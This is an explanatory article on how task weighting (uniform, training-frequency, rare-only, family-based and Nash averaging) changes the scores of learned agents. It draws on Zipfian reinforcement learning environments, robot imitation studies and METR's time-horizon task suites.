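# Testing learned agents on uniform or training-distribution task samples: how the choice changes the score

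## What uniform, training-distribution and rare-only evaluation measure

A learned agent is a program that has learned from experience how to choose actions in an environment, rather than following rules a programmer wrote. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns a numerical reward for the agent's actions and a training algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. To measure how good the trained agent is, an evaluator runs it many times and averages the results, so the score depends on which tasks the runs contain. An agent trained very often on a few tasks and rarely on many others can score close to 100% when the test repeats the training mixture, and far lower when every task has an equal share of the test. Both scores are valid averages of the same abilities, but they weight the tasks differently.

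A task (or item) is the unit that the evaluator samples and scores, such as an object to fetch, a level of a game or an instruction to follow. An episode is one attempt by the agent at one task. The training distribution gives the probability of each task appearing during training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe nearly all generalisation benchmarks as collections of levels or tasks, each identified by a number or a list of parameters, with one distribution over the collection for training and another for testing. They note that much other research in the field tests the agent on exactly the environment it trained on.

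Experience outside the laboratory is rarely even. For *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (2015), Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith put head cameras on 22 infants and examined over 72,000 images. Each infant's images contained the faces of 8.2 different people on average, but a few people appeared far more often than the rest. Smith and Slone write in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (2017) that the three most frequent people account for about 80% of all faces in such images. Suppose a face recogniser trained on the images of an infant who meets eight people always recognises the three most common faces and never recognises the other five. It would be right about 80% of the time on faces sampled as often as the infant sees them, but only 37.5% of the time (three out of eight) if all eight people appeared equally often.

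Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, built this kind of skew into three simulated environments. They drew training tasks from a Zipfian distribution, in which the task of rank k (rank 1 being the commonest) has probability

p(k) = (1/Z) · 1/k^α

where Z is the sum of 1/k^α over all the tasks, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α sets the skew. At α = 0 all tasks are equally likely; at α = 1 the second task is half as likely as the first and the third a third as likely, which is roughly the pattern of word frequencies in ordinary language. In Zipf's Playroom, one of the three environments, the agent stands in a simulated room with three objects and receives an instruction to lift one of them. It earns a reward of 1 for lifting the right object and 0 for lifting a wrong one, and either way the episode ends. There are 50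 objects in all, and the exponent for this lifting task is 3.

In a training-distribution evaluation, the evaluator draws test tasks with the same probabilities as in training. In a uniform evaluation, every task in the stated set is equally likely. In a rare-only evaluation, the evaluator draws only from the tasks that were least frequent in training, each equally likely. Chan and colleagues used the rarest 20%, which is 10 of the 50 Playroom objects. They added the uniform and rare-only evaluations because researchers usually score agents under the training frequencies, where failure in rare situations can have little effect on the average. The rare-only score measures competence in those situations alone, and the uniform score is a check against agents that improve on rare tasks by getting worse at common ones. The set-up is still in use. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving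 Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (2025) reuses two of Chan and colleagues' three environments, one of them with 10 maps and 10 objects instead of the original 20 of each.

### The score as a weighted average

Write sᵢ for the agent's success rate on task i, meaning the probability that it succeeds in an episode of that task. Write wᵢ for the task weight, the share of the final average that task i receives. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The score is then

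S = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

All three evaluations fit this formula. With N tasks and training probabilities pᵢ, the training-distribution score has wᵢ = pᵢ and the uniform score has wᵢ = 1/N. A rare-only score over the m rarest tasks has wᵢ = 1/m for those tasks and 0 for the others.

S is an expected value, and any test only estimates it. The success rate sᵢ is itself an average over everything else that varies between episodes. In the Playroom, for example, the starting positions of the agent and the objects change every episode, in both training and testing.

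Research on classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) makes the same distinction under other names. Plain accuracy on a dataset with unequal class sizes corresponds to the training-distribution score when the test data has the same class proportions as the training data. "Balanced accuracy", the plain mean of the accuracies for each class, corresponds to the uniform score. *A Skew-Sensitive Evaluation Framework for Imbalanced Data Classification* (2020) extends balanced accuracy to a sum with an importance weight for each class, which is the formula above with classes in place of tasks. Equal weights are also a choice, and they are sensible only where the tasks matter equally. Changing the weights does not always require a new test. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) obtains the accuracy on a balanced dataset by reweighting each existing example according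 to the frequency of its class, with no resampling.

The pᵢ must be the frequencies with which tasks actually came up, which can differ a good deal from the nominal distribution. With 50 objects and an exponent of 3, the Zipf formula works out to a probability of about 83% for the most common object. But Chan and colleagues drew three objects per room without replacement and then chose the target uniformly from those three, so no object can be the target in more than a third of lifting episodes. Weighting the most common object by 83% would therefore give the wrong training-distribution score.

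### Why the gap needs success to follow frequency

Subtract the uniform score from the training-distribution score:

gap = Σ pᵢ sᵢ − Σ (1/N) sᵢ = Σ (pᵢ − 1/N) sᵢ

The probabilities add up to 1, so their mean is 1/N, and the differences pᵢ − 1/N add up to zero. Subtracting the mean success rate s̄ from every sᵢ therefore leaves the sum unchanged:

gap = Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)(sᵢ − s̄) = N · Cov(p, s)

Here Cov(p, s) is the covariance across tasks: the average, over the N tasks, of the product of the two deviations from the mean. It is positive when success tends to be higher on the more frequent tasks. (The identity holds for the covariance that divides by N. With software that divides by N − 1, the factor in front becomes N − 1 as well.)

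Skewed training alone does not produce a gap between the training-distribution score and the uniform score. An agent that handles every task equally well gets the same score under any weights. Uneven ability also produces no gap if it is unrelated to how often tasks appear in training. If an agent does better on rare tasks than on common ones, the gap is negative, meaning the uniform score is higher.

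A gap of zero doesn't show that an agent is good, since an agent that fails at every task also has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues give a similar warning about the gap between training and test performance, which is zero for a model that performs at chance in both. The gap is worth reporting alongside the scores, but not in place of them. It also doesn't show why the scores differ, because the rare tasks may happen to be the hard ones.

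### The largest gap the weights allow

If success rates lie between 0 and 1, the two distributions alone put a ceiling on the gap. The ceiling is their total variation distance, which Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, define as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a finite list of tasks with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ it comes to half the sum of the absolute differences:

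TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no task in common. Gibbs and Su point out that some authors define it as twice this amount, so a value from another source needs checking before it is used as a bound.

The sum Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) sᵢ is largest when the success rate sᵢ is 1 wherever pᵢ is larger than qᵢ and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the sum of the positive differences. Because the positive and negative differences cancel overall, the positive ones make up half of the total absolute difference, which is the total variation distance, so that distance is the ceiling. *Markov Categories and Entropy* (2022) states the general version, in which the total variation distance is a supremum over functions with values between 0 and 1, such as a table of success rates.

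An evaluator can calculate this ceiling before running any episodes, because it doesn't depend on success rates. If it is three percentage points, the choice between the two samplings can change the score by at most three points. The ceiling applies to scores between 0 and 1. If task scores can range more widely, as they can after dividing by a human player's score, the evaluator has to multiply the ceiling by the width of the range.

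### A worked example with ten tasks

This example has ten tasks and a Zipf exponent of 2. The sum Z is about 1.55, and the training probabilities, from the most common task to the rarest, are 64.5%, 16.1%, 7.2%, 4.0%, 2.6%, 1.8%, 1.3%, 1.0%, 0.8% and 0.6%. The agent always succeeds on the three most common tasks and always fails on the other seven. The first row below gives its three scores, and the other rows give the scores for different patterns of success under the same weights. The rare-only column covers the rarest 20% of tasks, which here is two tasks. All the figures are calculated from these assumptions.

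| The agent succeeds on | Training-distribution score | Uniform score | Rare-only score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the three commonest tasks | 87.8% | 30% | 0% |
| the three rarest tasks | 2.5% | 30% | 100% |
| all but the rarest task | 99.4% | 90% | 50% |
| all but the commonest task | 35.5% | 90% | 100% |
| every task, half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first agent's training-distribution and uniform scores differ by 57.8 points. This gap can also be calculated from the covariance of pᵢ and sᵢ. The mean of the products pᵢsᵢ is 0.0878 and the product of the two means is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the covariance is 0.0578. Ten times this is 0.578, or 57.8 points.

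The largest possible gap between the two scores is slightly larger, at about 61 points, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Only the two most common tasks have a training probability above the uniform 10%, and they exceed it by 54.5 and 6.1 points. An agent that succeeded on only those two tasks would reach the maximum gap, scoring 80.7% on the training distribution and 20% on the uniform test. Succeeding on the third task as well would narrow the gap slightly, because that task makes up 7.2% of training and 10% of the uniform test.

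The first agent's uniform score is 30% whatever the exponent, but its training-distribution score would be 63% with an exponent of 1 and 97% with an exponent of 3. A high training-distribution score can therefore come from a capable agent or from a very skewed test, and a reader cannot tell which without the weights.

The uniform score also doesn't show which tasks an agent can do. The first two agents in the table both have a uniform score of 30%, but there is no task that both can do. The rare-only score distinguishes them, but it would not distinguish the second agent from the fourth, which can do three times as many tasks.

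### The same tasks with new weights

These calculations cover only tasks that the agent met in training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, provides a framework that applies directly here. It treats all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or world regions, each with its own fixed distribution. Training and test data differ in the proportions of the mixture. The paper calls this subpopulation shift when every test domain also occurs in training and only the proportions change, and domain generalization when the test domains are all new.

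Uniform evaluation over tasks seen in training is a case of subpopulation shift. The 30% in the example is the agent's score on ten tasks it saw in training, seven of which it never learned to do. Claims about held-out tasks, which never appeared in training, need a different test. The line between seen and held-out tasks is not always sharp, since, as Koh and colleagues note, a test domain may be present in the training data at a very low frequency. A task with a positive sampling probability may also never come up in a finite training run, so the logged counts are worth checking before describing a task as seen.

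In this setting, Koh and colleagues usually judge a model by its worst domain rather than by an average. In one of their examples, a classifier of land use in satellite images is right 55.3% of the time for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, so its score is 32.8%. Under this rule, the agent in the table that fails only on the rarest task would score 0%, compared with a uniform average of 90%.

The formulas rest on one assumption: the success rate sᵢ stays the same when the sampling changes. That requires an agent that does not go on learning during the test, and it requires episodes of task i to be alike in both tests in everything else that affects success. If the success rate on task i is sᵢ under training sampling and sᵢ′ under uniform sampling, the gap has two parts:

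gap = Σ (pᵢ − 1/N) sᵢ + (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ′)

The covariance result and the ceiling apply only to the first part. The second part may be nonzero in the Playroom, because Chan and colleagues drew all three objects in the room from the distribution being tested. Switching to uniform sampling therefore changed the two wrong objects as well as the target.

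## How far scores fall when agents trained on skewed experience are tested uniformly

Chan and colleagues' 2022 study is the main source of measurements for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues knew of no earlier work that trained such agents on explicitly Zipfian experience and then tested them on the rare part of it. The closest earlier work they cite is Frank, Mannor and Precup's 2008 work on rare events, which used problems small enough to list every situation in a table.

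Their main agent is IMPALA, a 2018 algorithm in which many copies of the agent act in parallel while a central learner updates the network they share. They trained each agent design three times, from different random starting points, until performance levelled off. They reported the median run's median score over a long stretch of late training. Each evaluation in Zipf's Playroom ran 1,000 episodes. They tuned the training settings by hand using only the score on the skewed training tasks, so the uniform and rare-only tests did not influence the tuning.

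### Lifting one of 50 objects

In the Playroom's lifting task, Chan and colleagues report training-distribution scores of 97% to 100% for their agents. IMPALA scored 99.9% on that test but 65% on the uniform test and 59% on the rare-only test, drops of about 35 and 41 points.

The problem would barely have shown in the training score. A calculation from the published design shows that any of the ten rarest objects is the target in only about one in 1,800 training episodes, so failing all of those episodes would lower an agent's training score by about a twentieth of a percentage point.

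The same calculation explains why the uniform and rare-only scores are so close. The 40 objects outside the ten most common make up only about 2% of training targets, but 80% of targets under uniform sampling. With an exponent of 3, nearly all the objects are rare in training, and the "rarest 20%" are only the least frequent of these.

Part of the drop may come from the change in the two wrong objects. During training, the room almost always contains the most common object and usually the second most common as well. An agent asked for an unfamiliar object can then succeed by lifting the one it doesn't recognise. This doesn't work under uniform sampling, because the wrong objects are mostly unfamiliar too. Chan and colleagues give no results for rare targets among common objects, so there is no way to tell how much of the 35 points comes from this.

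### Rare objects on rare maps

Zipf's Gridworld has 20 two-dimensional maps, each with nine rooms and 20 objects in fixed places. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares around it and a picture of the object it has to reach. Touching any other object ends the episode without reward. In training, both the map and the target follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 2. IMPALA scored 85% on the training distribution, 69% on uniformly sampled tasks and 24% on rare tasks alone.

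"Rare" is defined more narrowly in the Gridworld than in the Playroom. The Gridworld's rare-only test covers only the four rarest objects on the four rarest maps, which is 16 of the 400 combinations of map and object. It excludes common objects on rare maps and rare objects on common maps. By calculation, those 16 combinations come up in about one training episode in 18,000, while the most common object on the most common map accounts for 39% of training. Because the two tests differ in how rare their tasks are, the gap between the Gridworld's 24% and the Playroom's 59% doesn't show which environment is harder.

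The narrow definition also explains why the uniform score falls by only 16 points while the rare-only score falls by 61. Only 16 of the 400 combinations are rare, so they have little effect on a uniform average. If IMPALA scores 24% on them and 69% overall, it averages about 71% on the other 384, so leaving out the rare ones would raise the uniform score by only two points. A uniform test can therefore miss a severe failure if it affects a small enough share of the tasks.

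Only 35 of the 400 combinations are more frequent in training than in a uniform test, and together they make up 92% of training. An agent that had learned only those 35 would score 92% on the training distribution and 9% on the uniform test. IMPALA scored 85% and 69% respectively, so it must have learned a great deal about combinations it rarely met, perhaps because an agent that can search a map and match a picture doesn't need to memorise every route.

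When Chan and colleagues trained IMPALA to also reconstruct what it saw, its training score in the Gridworld rose to 99%, but it scored 29% when tested only on the rare combinations. Scores also fell in Zipf's Labyrinth and in a Playroom task of putting objects into boxes, but those results are harder to interpret because of differences in difficulty and combinations the agent had never practised.

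### Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

A reinforcement learning agent affects its own training data. If one goal is rewarded more often than the others, the agent may pursue that goal even when it should not, and so get even less experience with the others. Chan and colleagues expected this to put the agent at a disadvantage compared with a supervised classifier, which learns from labelled examples and does not affect which ones it receives.

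A "finding" task in the Playroom tested the idea. The agent starts facing two objects, one on the left and one on the right, and has to approach the one named in the instruction. The classifier used the same image and language encoders as the agent, received only the first image and the instruction, and had to answer "left" or "right".

The reinforcement learning agent scored 100% on the training distribution, 78% under uniform sampling and 66% on the ten rarest objects. The classifier scored 100%, 79% and 64% on the same tests. Their learning curves were very similar when plotted against the number of updates.

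Skewed data alone is therefore enough to cause a drop of this size, even without exploration or delayed rewards. Exploration could still matter, though. Chan and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out: the agent skews its own experience, but it also sees each rare object from many distances and angles as it moves around, which the classifier does not. The finding task is also very short, so the agent's choices have less opportunity to distort what it learns than in the Gridworld, where it has to search several rooms to reach its first reward on a map.

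### Correcting for chance

An agent that ignores the instruction and always lifts something will be right a third of the time in the lifting task, so 59% is less impressive than it looks. If s is the score and c is the score that blind guessing would get, the usual correction is

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

The corrected score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. It equals the share of episodes the agent solves without guessing, provided it guesses at random in all the others. For lifting, with c = 1/3, the correction lowers the uniform score from 65% to about 48% and the rare-only score from 59% to about 39%. The correction is too severe for an agent that sometimes lifts nothing, because that agent's chance level is below 1/3.

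For the finding task, with c = 1/2, the agent's 78% becomes 56% and its 66% becomes 32%. These figures are still slightly too high, because the task's two objects can be identical, and Chan and colleagues counted either choice as correct when they were. If the draws are independent, the objects match in one episode in ten on the rare-only test and one in 50 on the uniform test, which raises the chance level to 55% and 51% respectively. The table uses these chance levels and, for the Gridworld, a chance level of one in 20.

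| Task and learner | Training distribution | Uniform | Rare-only | Uniform, corrected | Rare-only, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifting, IMPALA | 99.9% | 65% | 59% | 48% | 39% |
| Finding, reinforcement learning | 100% | 78% | 66% | 55% | 24% |
| Finding, classifier | 100% | 79% | 64% | 57% | 20% |
| Gridworld, IMPALA | 85% | 69% | 24% | 67% | 20% |

After correction, the agent scores lower on rare objects in finding (24%) than in lifting (39%), although its raw score was higher in finding (66%) than in lifting (59%). The correction also widens the gap between the uniform and rare-only scores in both Playroom tasks, from 6 points to 9 in lifting and from 12 to 31 in finding.

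The training column has no correction because the skew changes what an uninformed agent can score. In the Gridworld, an agent that ignored the picture of the target and always walked to the most common object on each map would be right in 63% of training episodes, 5% of uniform episodes and no rare-only episodes. That 63% is the baseline for IMPALA's 85%. In the finding task, if the exponent is 3 as in lifting, the two objects are identical in about 70% of training episodes, and an agent that ignored the instruction would score about 85%. In lifting, by contrast, an agent that ignored the instruction would score a third under any sampling.

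An agent that recognises the wrong objects can rule them out, so it may not guess blindly, as the correction above assumes. Suppose an agent knows 16 of the 50 objects perfectly and the other 34 not at all, and guesses only among the objects it doesn't know. It would score 64% in the uniform lifting test, close to IMPALA's 65%, and the correction would imply that it knew the answer in nearly half of all episodes. In the uniform finding test it would score 78%, the same as IMPALA. Agents usually have partial knowledge of some objects, and this model fits the rare-only scores less well. Still, it shows that the two uniform scores could reflect the same amount of learning, and that an agent could achieve either one while knowing only about a third of the objects.

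### How firm the numbers are

Chan and colleagues claim only that existing methods cannot handle long-tailed experience consistently, and say their results don't show that the methods can never do so. They also warn against reading much into differences between their agents, because the number of runs was small. They note that scores might have kept rising slowly with longer training.

The "± 0.02" on the paper's lifting scores is the median absolute deviation across three runs. With only three runs, this is the distance from the median run to the nearer of the other two, so the remaining run could be much further away. This matters little for the 35-point drop because the drop is so large, but the 6-point difference between the uniform and rare-only lifting scores is less certain.

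A more serious omission is a uniformly trained agent as a control. According to the paper's introduction, performance on rare situations remains substantially lower than what agents achieve when training is uniform, but none of the paper's tables, including those in the appendix on training performance, contains a score for such an agent. The drop from 99.9% to 65% is between one agent's scores under two samplings. The published figures don't show how much of that drop would disappear if the agent had practised every object equally often.

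### Few repeats on newer agents

Very little work from 2025 or 2026 repeats the three-way comparison. One paper that does, *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, still uses IMPALA as its baseline. It reports a failed attempt to reproduce the original results with 20 maps, followed by a test in a smaller Gridworld, where IMPALA scored 88.3%, 41.1% and 0.0%. An earlier version of the paper appeared at a workshop in 2022, so the results are hardly evidence about newer agents.

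Research on robot control comes closest to filling the gap. In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained miniVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. It learned ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated object-handling benchmark, by imitating demonstrations rather than from rewards. The skewed training set has 46 demonstrations of the most common task and five of the rarest. The paper reports success for each task, which is enough to calculate all three scores if each task's share of the demonstrations serves as its training weight. Zhu and colleagues also trained the same model on a nearly balanced set, with 38 to 47 demonstrations per task, and the same three sets of weights can be applied to its results.

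| Training set | Weighted by the skewed demonstrations | Uniform | Two rarest tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skewed (154 demonstrations) | 42% | 27% | 2% |
| Balanced (435 demonstrations) | 65% | 52% | 21% |

The model trained on the skewed set (first row) scores 15 points lower with uniform weights than with training weights, a smaller drop than in the lifting result. The model with balanced training drops by 13 points under the same change of weights, so most of the gap exists without any skew in training, because the rare tasks in this set are also hard. The harm from the skewed training set is clearer in the uniform scores, which are 52% with balanced training and 27% with skewed training. That difference is not purely an effect of skew, since the balanced set has almost three times as many demonstrations.

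Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, used the same ten tasks and type of model as Zhu and colleagues but found a smaller fall, from about 57% with balanced training to 41% with skewed training. They also found that scores on some of the common tasks rose after skewed training, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that scores fell on all ten tasks.

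A small experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests what goes wrong on rare tasks. They placed two objects on either side of a container and trained a model to fetch whichever one the instruction named. They kept the number of demonstrations for one object fixed and cut the number for the other by up to a factor of 20. As the imbalance grew, the model more often set off towards the frequent object when told to fetch the rare one. Swapping the roles of the two objects reversed the direction of the error, which argues against a built-in preference for one side. Demonstrations of the rare object became scarcer both in absolute terms and relative to the other object's, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Because the errors are biased towards the common object, a model that makes them can score below the nominal chance level whenever a common object is present.

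## Deciding what counts as one task and how much each task weighs

A uniform evaluation gives every task the same weight, so how the evaluator divides the work into tasks can change an agent's score even if its abilities stay the same. In the ten-task example, the agent succeeds on the three most common tasks and fails on the other seven, so its uniform score is 30%. If the evaluator splits the most common task into ten variants, for instance by placing the same object on ten different shelves, and the agent succeeds on all of them, its score rises to 12 out of 19, or 63%. If the evaluator instead splits the rarest task into ten variants and the agent fails them all, its score falls to 3 out of 19, or 16%.

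The training-distribution score stays at 87.8% throughout, because the ten variants share the original task's training probability. Rare-only scores can change, because each variant is rarer than the original task and may fall into the rarest group. That group also depends on which units are ranked. The Gridworld's rare-only test has only 16 map-object combinations because Chan and colleagues ranked maps and objects separately. Ranking all 400 combinations by training probability and taking the rarest 20% would have given 80, including the tenth most common object on the rarest map.

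### Objects, combinations and families

Suppose a simulated robot has to fetch a cup, a bowl, a spoon, a ball or a key. The cup appears on six maps and each of the other objects on one, which makes ten object-map pairs. The cup, bowl and spoon tasks form a tableware family, while the ball and key tasks each form their own family. The robot always fetches the tableware but never the ball or the key.

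| Unit with equal weight | Number of units | Weight on tableware | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object-map pair | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Object | 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Family | 3 | 33% | 33% |

An evaluator could call any of these three scores "uniform". The total variation distance between two sets of weights again gives the largest possible gap between their scores. For pair weights and family weights it is 47 points, and this agent's two scores differ by that full amount.

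The right unit depends on the claim. To support a claim that the robot can fetch most household objects, an evaluator should average each object's results over its maps, then weight the objects equally. For a claim about most combinations of object and map, each pair should get equal weight. Recording results at the finest level is safest, because an evaluator can average pairs by object later but cannot recover the pair results from an object's average.

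Pooling episodes can unintentionally change how much each task weighs. If the cup gets 100 episodes and the key gets 10, a plain average over episodes gives the cup ten times the weight of the key. Averaging within each task first removes this effect.

Similar tasks can also be common or rare together in the training distribution. In Zipf's Labyrinth, the third of Chan and colleagues' environments, the 30 tasks are ordered by type, and their training probabilities follow that order. The six tasks in the rare-only test may therefore cover fewer than six distinct skills. Chan and colleagues also trained agents with the order reversed, so that their results would not depend on one arrangement.

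### Nash averaging as a reply to duplicated tasks

Identifying near-copy tasks by hand becomes harder as a test suite grows. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that handles copies automatically. It is meant to produce a score that, unlike a uniform average, stays the same when someone adds a redundant task or agent.

Nash averaging treats the table of results as a game between two players. One player chooses a mix of agents to maximize the average score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimize it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. Each agent's Nash average is its mean score under the equilibrium mix of tasks.

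The table below gives an invented example with two agents and two tasks.

| Agent | Task X | Task Y | Uniform score | Uniform score with X listed three times | Nash average, either list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

With two tasks, the task player puts half the weight on each, and both agents score 60%. Any other mix would favour one agent, and the agent player would pick that agent and score more than 60%. When X appears three times, the task player still puts half the weight on X in total, but can split that half among the three copies in any proportion, so there are many equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads the weight most evenly and gives each copy a sixth. The agents remain tied under the Nash average, while the uniform score puts A 25 points ahead.

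Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games, after rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. The human tied with the best programs, and the researchers concluded that the usual claim of better-than-human performance reflects a set of games skewed towards those that suit current programs. The tie is weak evidence for this, because all agents that carry weight at an equilibrium must have the same Nash average.

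Nash averaging has a serious weakness, which Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, call adversarial task selection. The task player picks the hardest mix of tasks and can ignore most of the data. On results for eight agents and 54 Atari games, Nash averaging put all its weight on four games: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. When Lanctot and colleagues added a random player and a human to the table, it again chose four games, but only Breakout was on both lists. A task's weight can therefore depend on which other agents are in the comparison.

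Rescaling also matters. Lanctot and colleagues point out that on the raw Atari scores, the task player would put all the weight on the skiing game, where every agent's score is a large negative number. The same thing can happen with success rates. If the example had a third task on which A scored 10% and B scored 5%, the task player would put all the weight on that task.

Nash averaging is even less useful to an evaluator with only one agent. The agent player has no choice to make, so the task player picks the agent's worst task, and the Nash average is the agent's score on that task.

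Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with the weights. Lanctot and colleagues trace the problem to the method's invariance to copies of a task, which prevents the evaluator from giving an important task more weight by including it more often. Their alternative treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and the evaluator decides how many votes each task has. This avoids comparing scores across tasks, but it produces a ranking of agents rather than a success rate.

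*Deviation Ratings* (2025) takes the opposite view, presenting invariance as the way to include all available data without curating it, which matters for language models that have to answer a wide variety of prompts. Both arguments have force, because invariance protects against accidental copies but also overrides deliberate emphasis.

Comparing agent rankings can help an evaluator find duplicate tasks, because agents should rank in the same order on identical tasks. Lanctot and colleagues found no two of the 54 Atari games with the same ranking of the eight agents, which rules out exact copies. Some games could still be very similar, since two rankings differ even if only two closely matched agents swap places.

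### Task families in METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in California, uses a simpler remedy for similar tasks. It measures an AI agent by its time horizon, the length of software task at which the agent succeeds on half its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR fits a curve relating each agent's success to task length, and groups similar tasks into families. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and weighted each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family, to reduce the influence of large families.

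Square-root weighting gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so the whole family has a weight of √n. A family of 20 tasks therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one. It would count 20 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and the same if all families had equal weight. In the fetching example, where the three families have three, one and one objects, square-root weighting gives a score of 46%, between the 60% from weighting objects equally and the 33% from weighting families equally.

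Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that equal task weights target the average for a task drawn at random from the list, while equal family weights target the average for a family drawn at random. Square-root weighting falls between the two, and they describe it as a heuristic. It can be judged by how much independent information a family contains. If the results of any two tasks in a family have correlation ρ, n tasks are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Setting this equal to √n gives ρ = 1/(1 + √n), which is 0.33 for a family of four and 0.18 for a family of 20. The square root therefore suits families of moderately related tasks and gives families of near-copies too much weight.

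Nguyen and Fithian compared their own statistical models with a version of METR's by scoring the models' predictions under all three weightings, and their models came out ahead under each. The result therefore does not depend on which of the three ways of weighting families the evaluator chooses, although it still depends on which tasks are in the suite.

For METR's estimates, the choice of tasks matters much more than the square-root weighting of task families. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that dropping the family weights changes time horizons by less than 10%. Leaving out the 34 public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to just over seven. METR traced the difference almost entirely to RE-Bench, a set of five long research-engineering tasks. These are only about 2% of the 228 tasks, but few other tasks constrain the curve at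 that length.

METR had changed the suite itself two months earlier. For Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Changing a suite changes the task weights, because adding a task raises its weight from zero and removing one lowers its weight to zero. If all tasks weigh the same, the 73 new ones carry 32% of the total weight, so the additions and removals alone could move a plain average success rate by as much as 32 points.

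The estimated horizons moved in different directions for older and newer models.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so what it was estimating had also changed slightly.

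METR changed its testing software at the same time, which complicates the comparison. It attributes only a small share of the shifts to the software, and one row of the table supports this. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, so the 35% fall in that model's estimate must come from the tasks and from chance. Chance could explain much of the shifts, since most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals. However, METR points out that those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. The figures predate a statistical correction in March 2026 that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

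### Which question each set of weights answers

Once the evaluator has fixed the list of tasks, the weights determine what the score measures. To compare the options, we use the same ten training probabilities as before, from 64.5% down to 0.6%, and an agent whose success rate falls in steps of ten points, from 100% on the most common task to 10% on the rarest.

| Weights | Question | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
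| Training frequency | How often does the agent succeed if tasks keep arriving as they did in training? | 91% |
| Equal | How well does it do on a task picked at random from the list? | 55% |
| Rare-only | How well does it do on the two tasks it practised least? | 15% |
| Expected use | How often will it succeed on the tasks people will give it? | depends on the use |
| Worst case | How well does it do on its weakest task? | 10% |

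Weighting tasks by their training frequency estimates an agent's performance in real use only if the mix of tasks in use resembles the mix in training. Designers often choose the training mix for reasons other than matching use. Chan and colleagues, for example, chose the skew in their environments to make learning difficult but not impossible. Where records of real use exist, an evaluator can take the weights from them.

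Weights based on expected use can also account for the harm a failure does. If uᵢ is how often task i comes up in use and cᵢ is the harm from failing it once, weights proportional to uᵢcᵢ give a score that falls linearly as expected harm rises. Chan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which encounters people less often than lane markers but has a greater need to respond correctly to people. Suppose use matches training in the ten-task example, but failing the rarest task does 100 times as much harm as failing any other. That task's weight rises from 0.6% to 39%, and the agent's score drops from 91% to 59%.

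### Weights between uniform and training frequency

A single formula connects equal weights with training weights:

wᵢ = pᵢ^τ / Σ pⱼ^τ

The sum runs over all the tasks and makes the weights add up to 1. At τ = 0 every pᵢ^τ is 1, so the weights are equal. At τ = 1 the weights are the training probabilities. Values between 0 and 1 make the weights more even than the training probabilities but not equal, and negative values give the rarest tasks the most weight. If the training distribution is Zipfian with exponent α, the weights are Zipfian with exponent ατ. The formula assumes that every pᵢ is above zero, so it can't be used to weight held-out tasks.

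In the ten-task example, the score rises from 55% at τ = 0 to 65% at 0.25, 76% at 0.5, 85% at 0.75 and 91% at 1. The slope of the score curve at any τ is the covariance between ln pᵢ and sᵢ, calculated with the weights for that τ. Plotting the curve shows how much a conclusion depends on the weights, which the score at a single τ cannot show.

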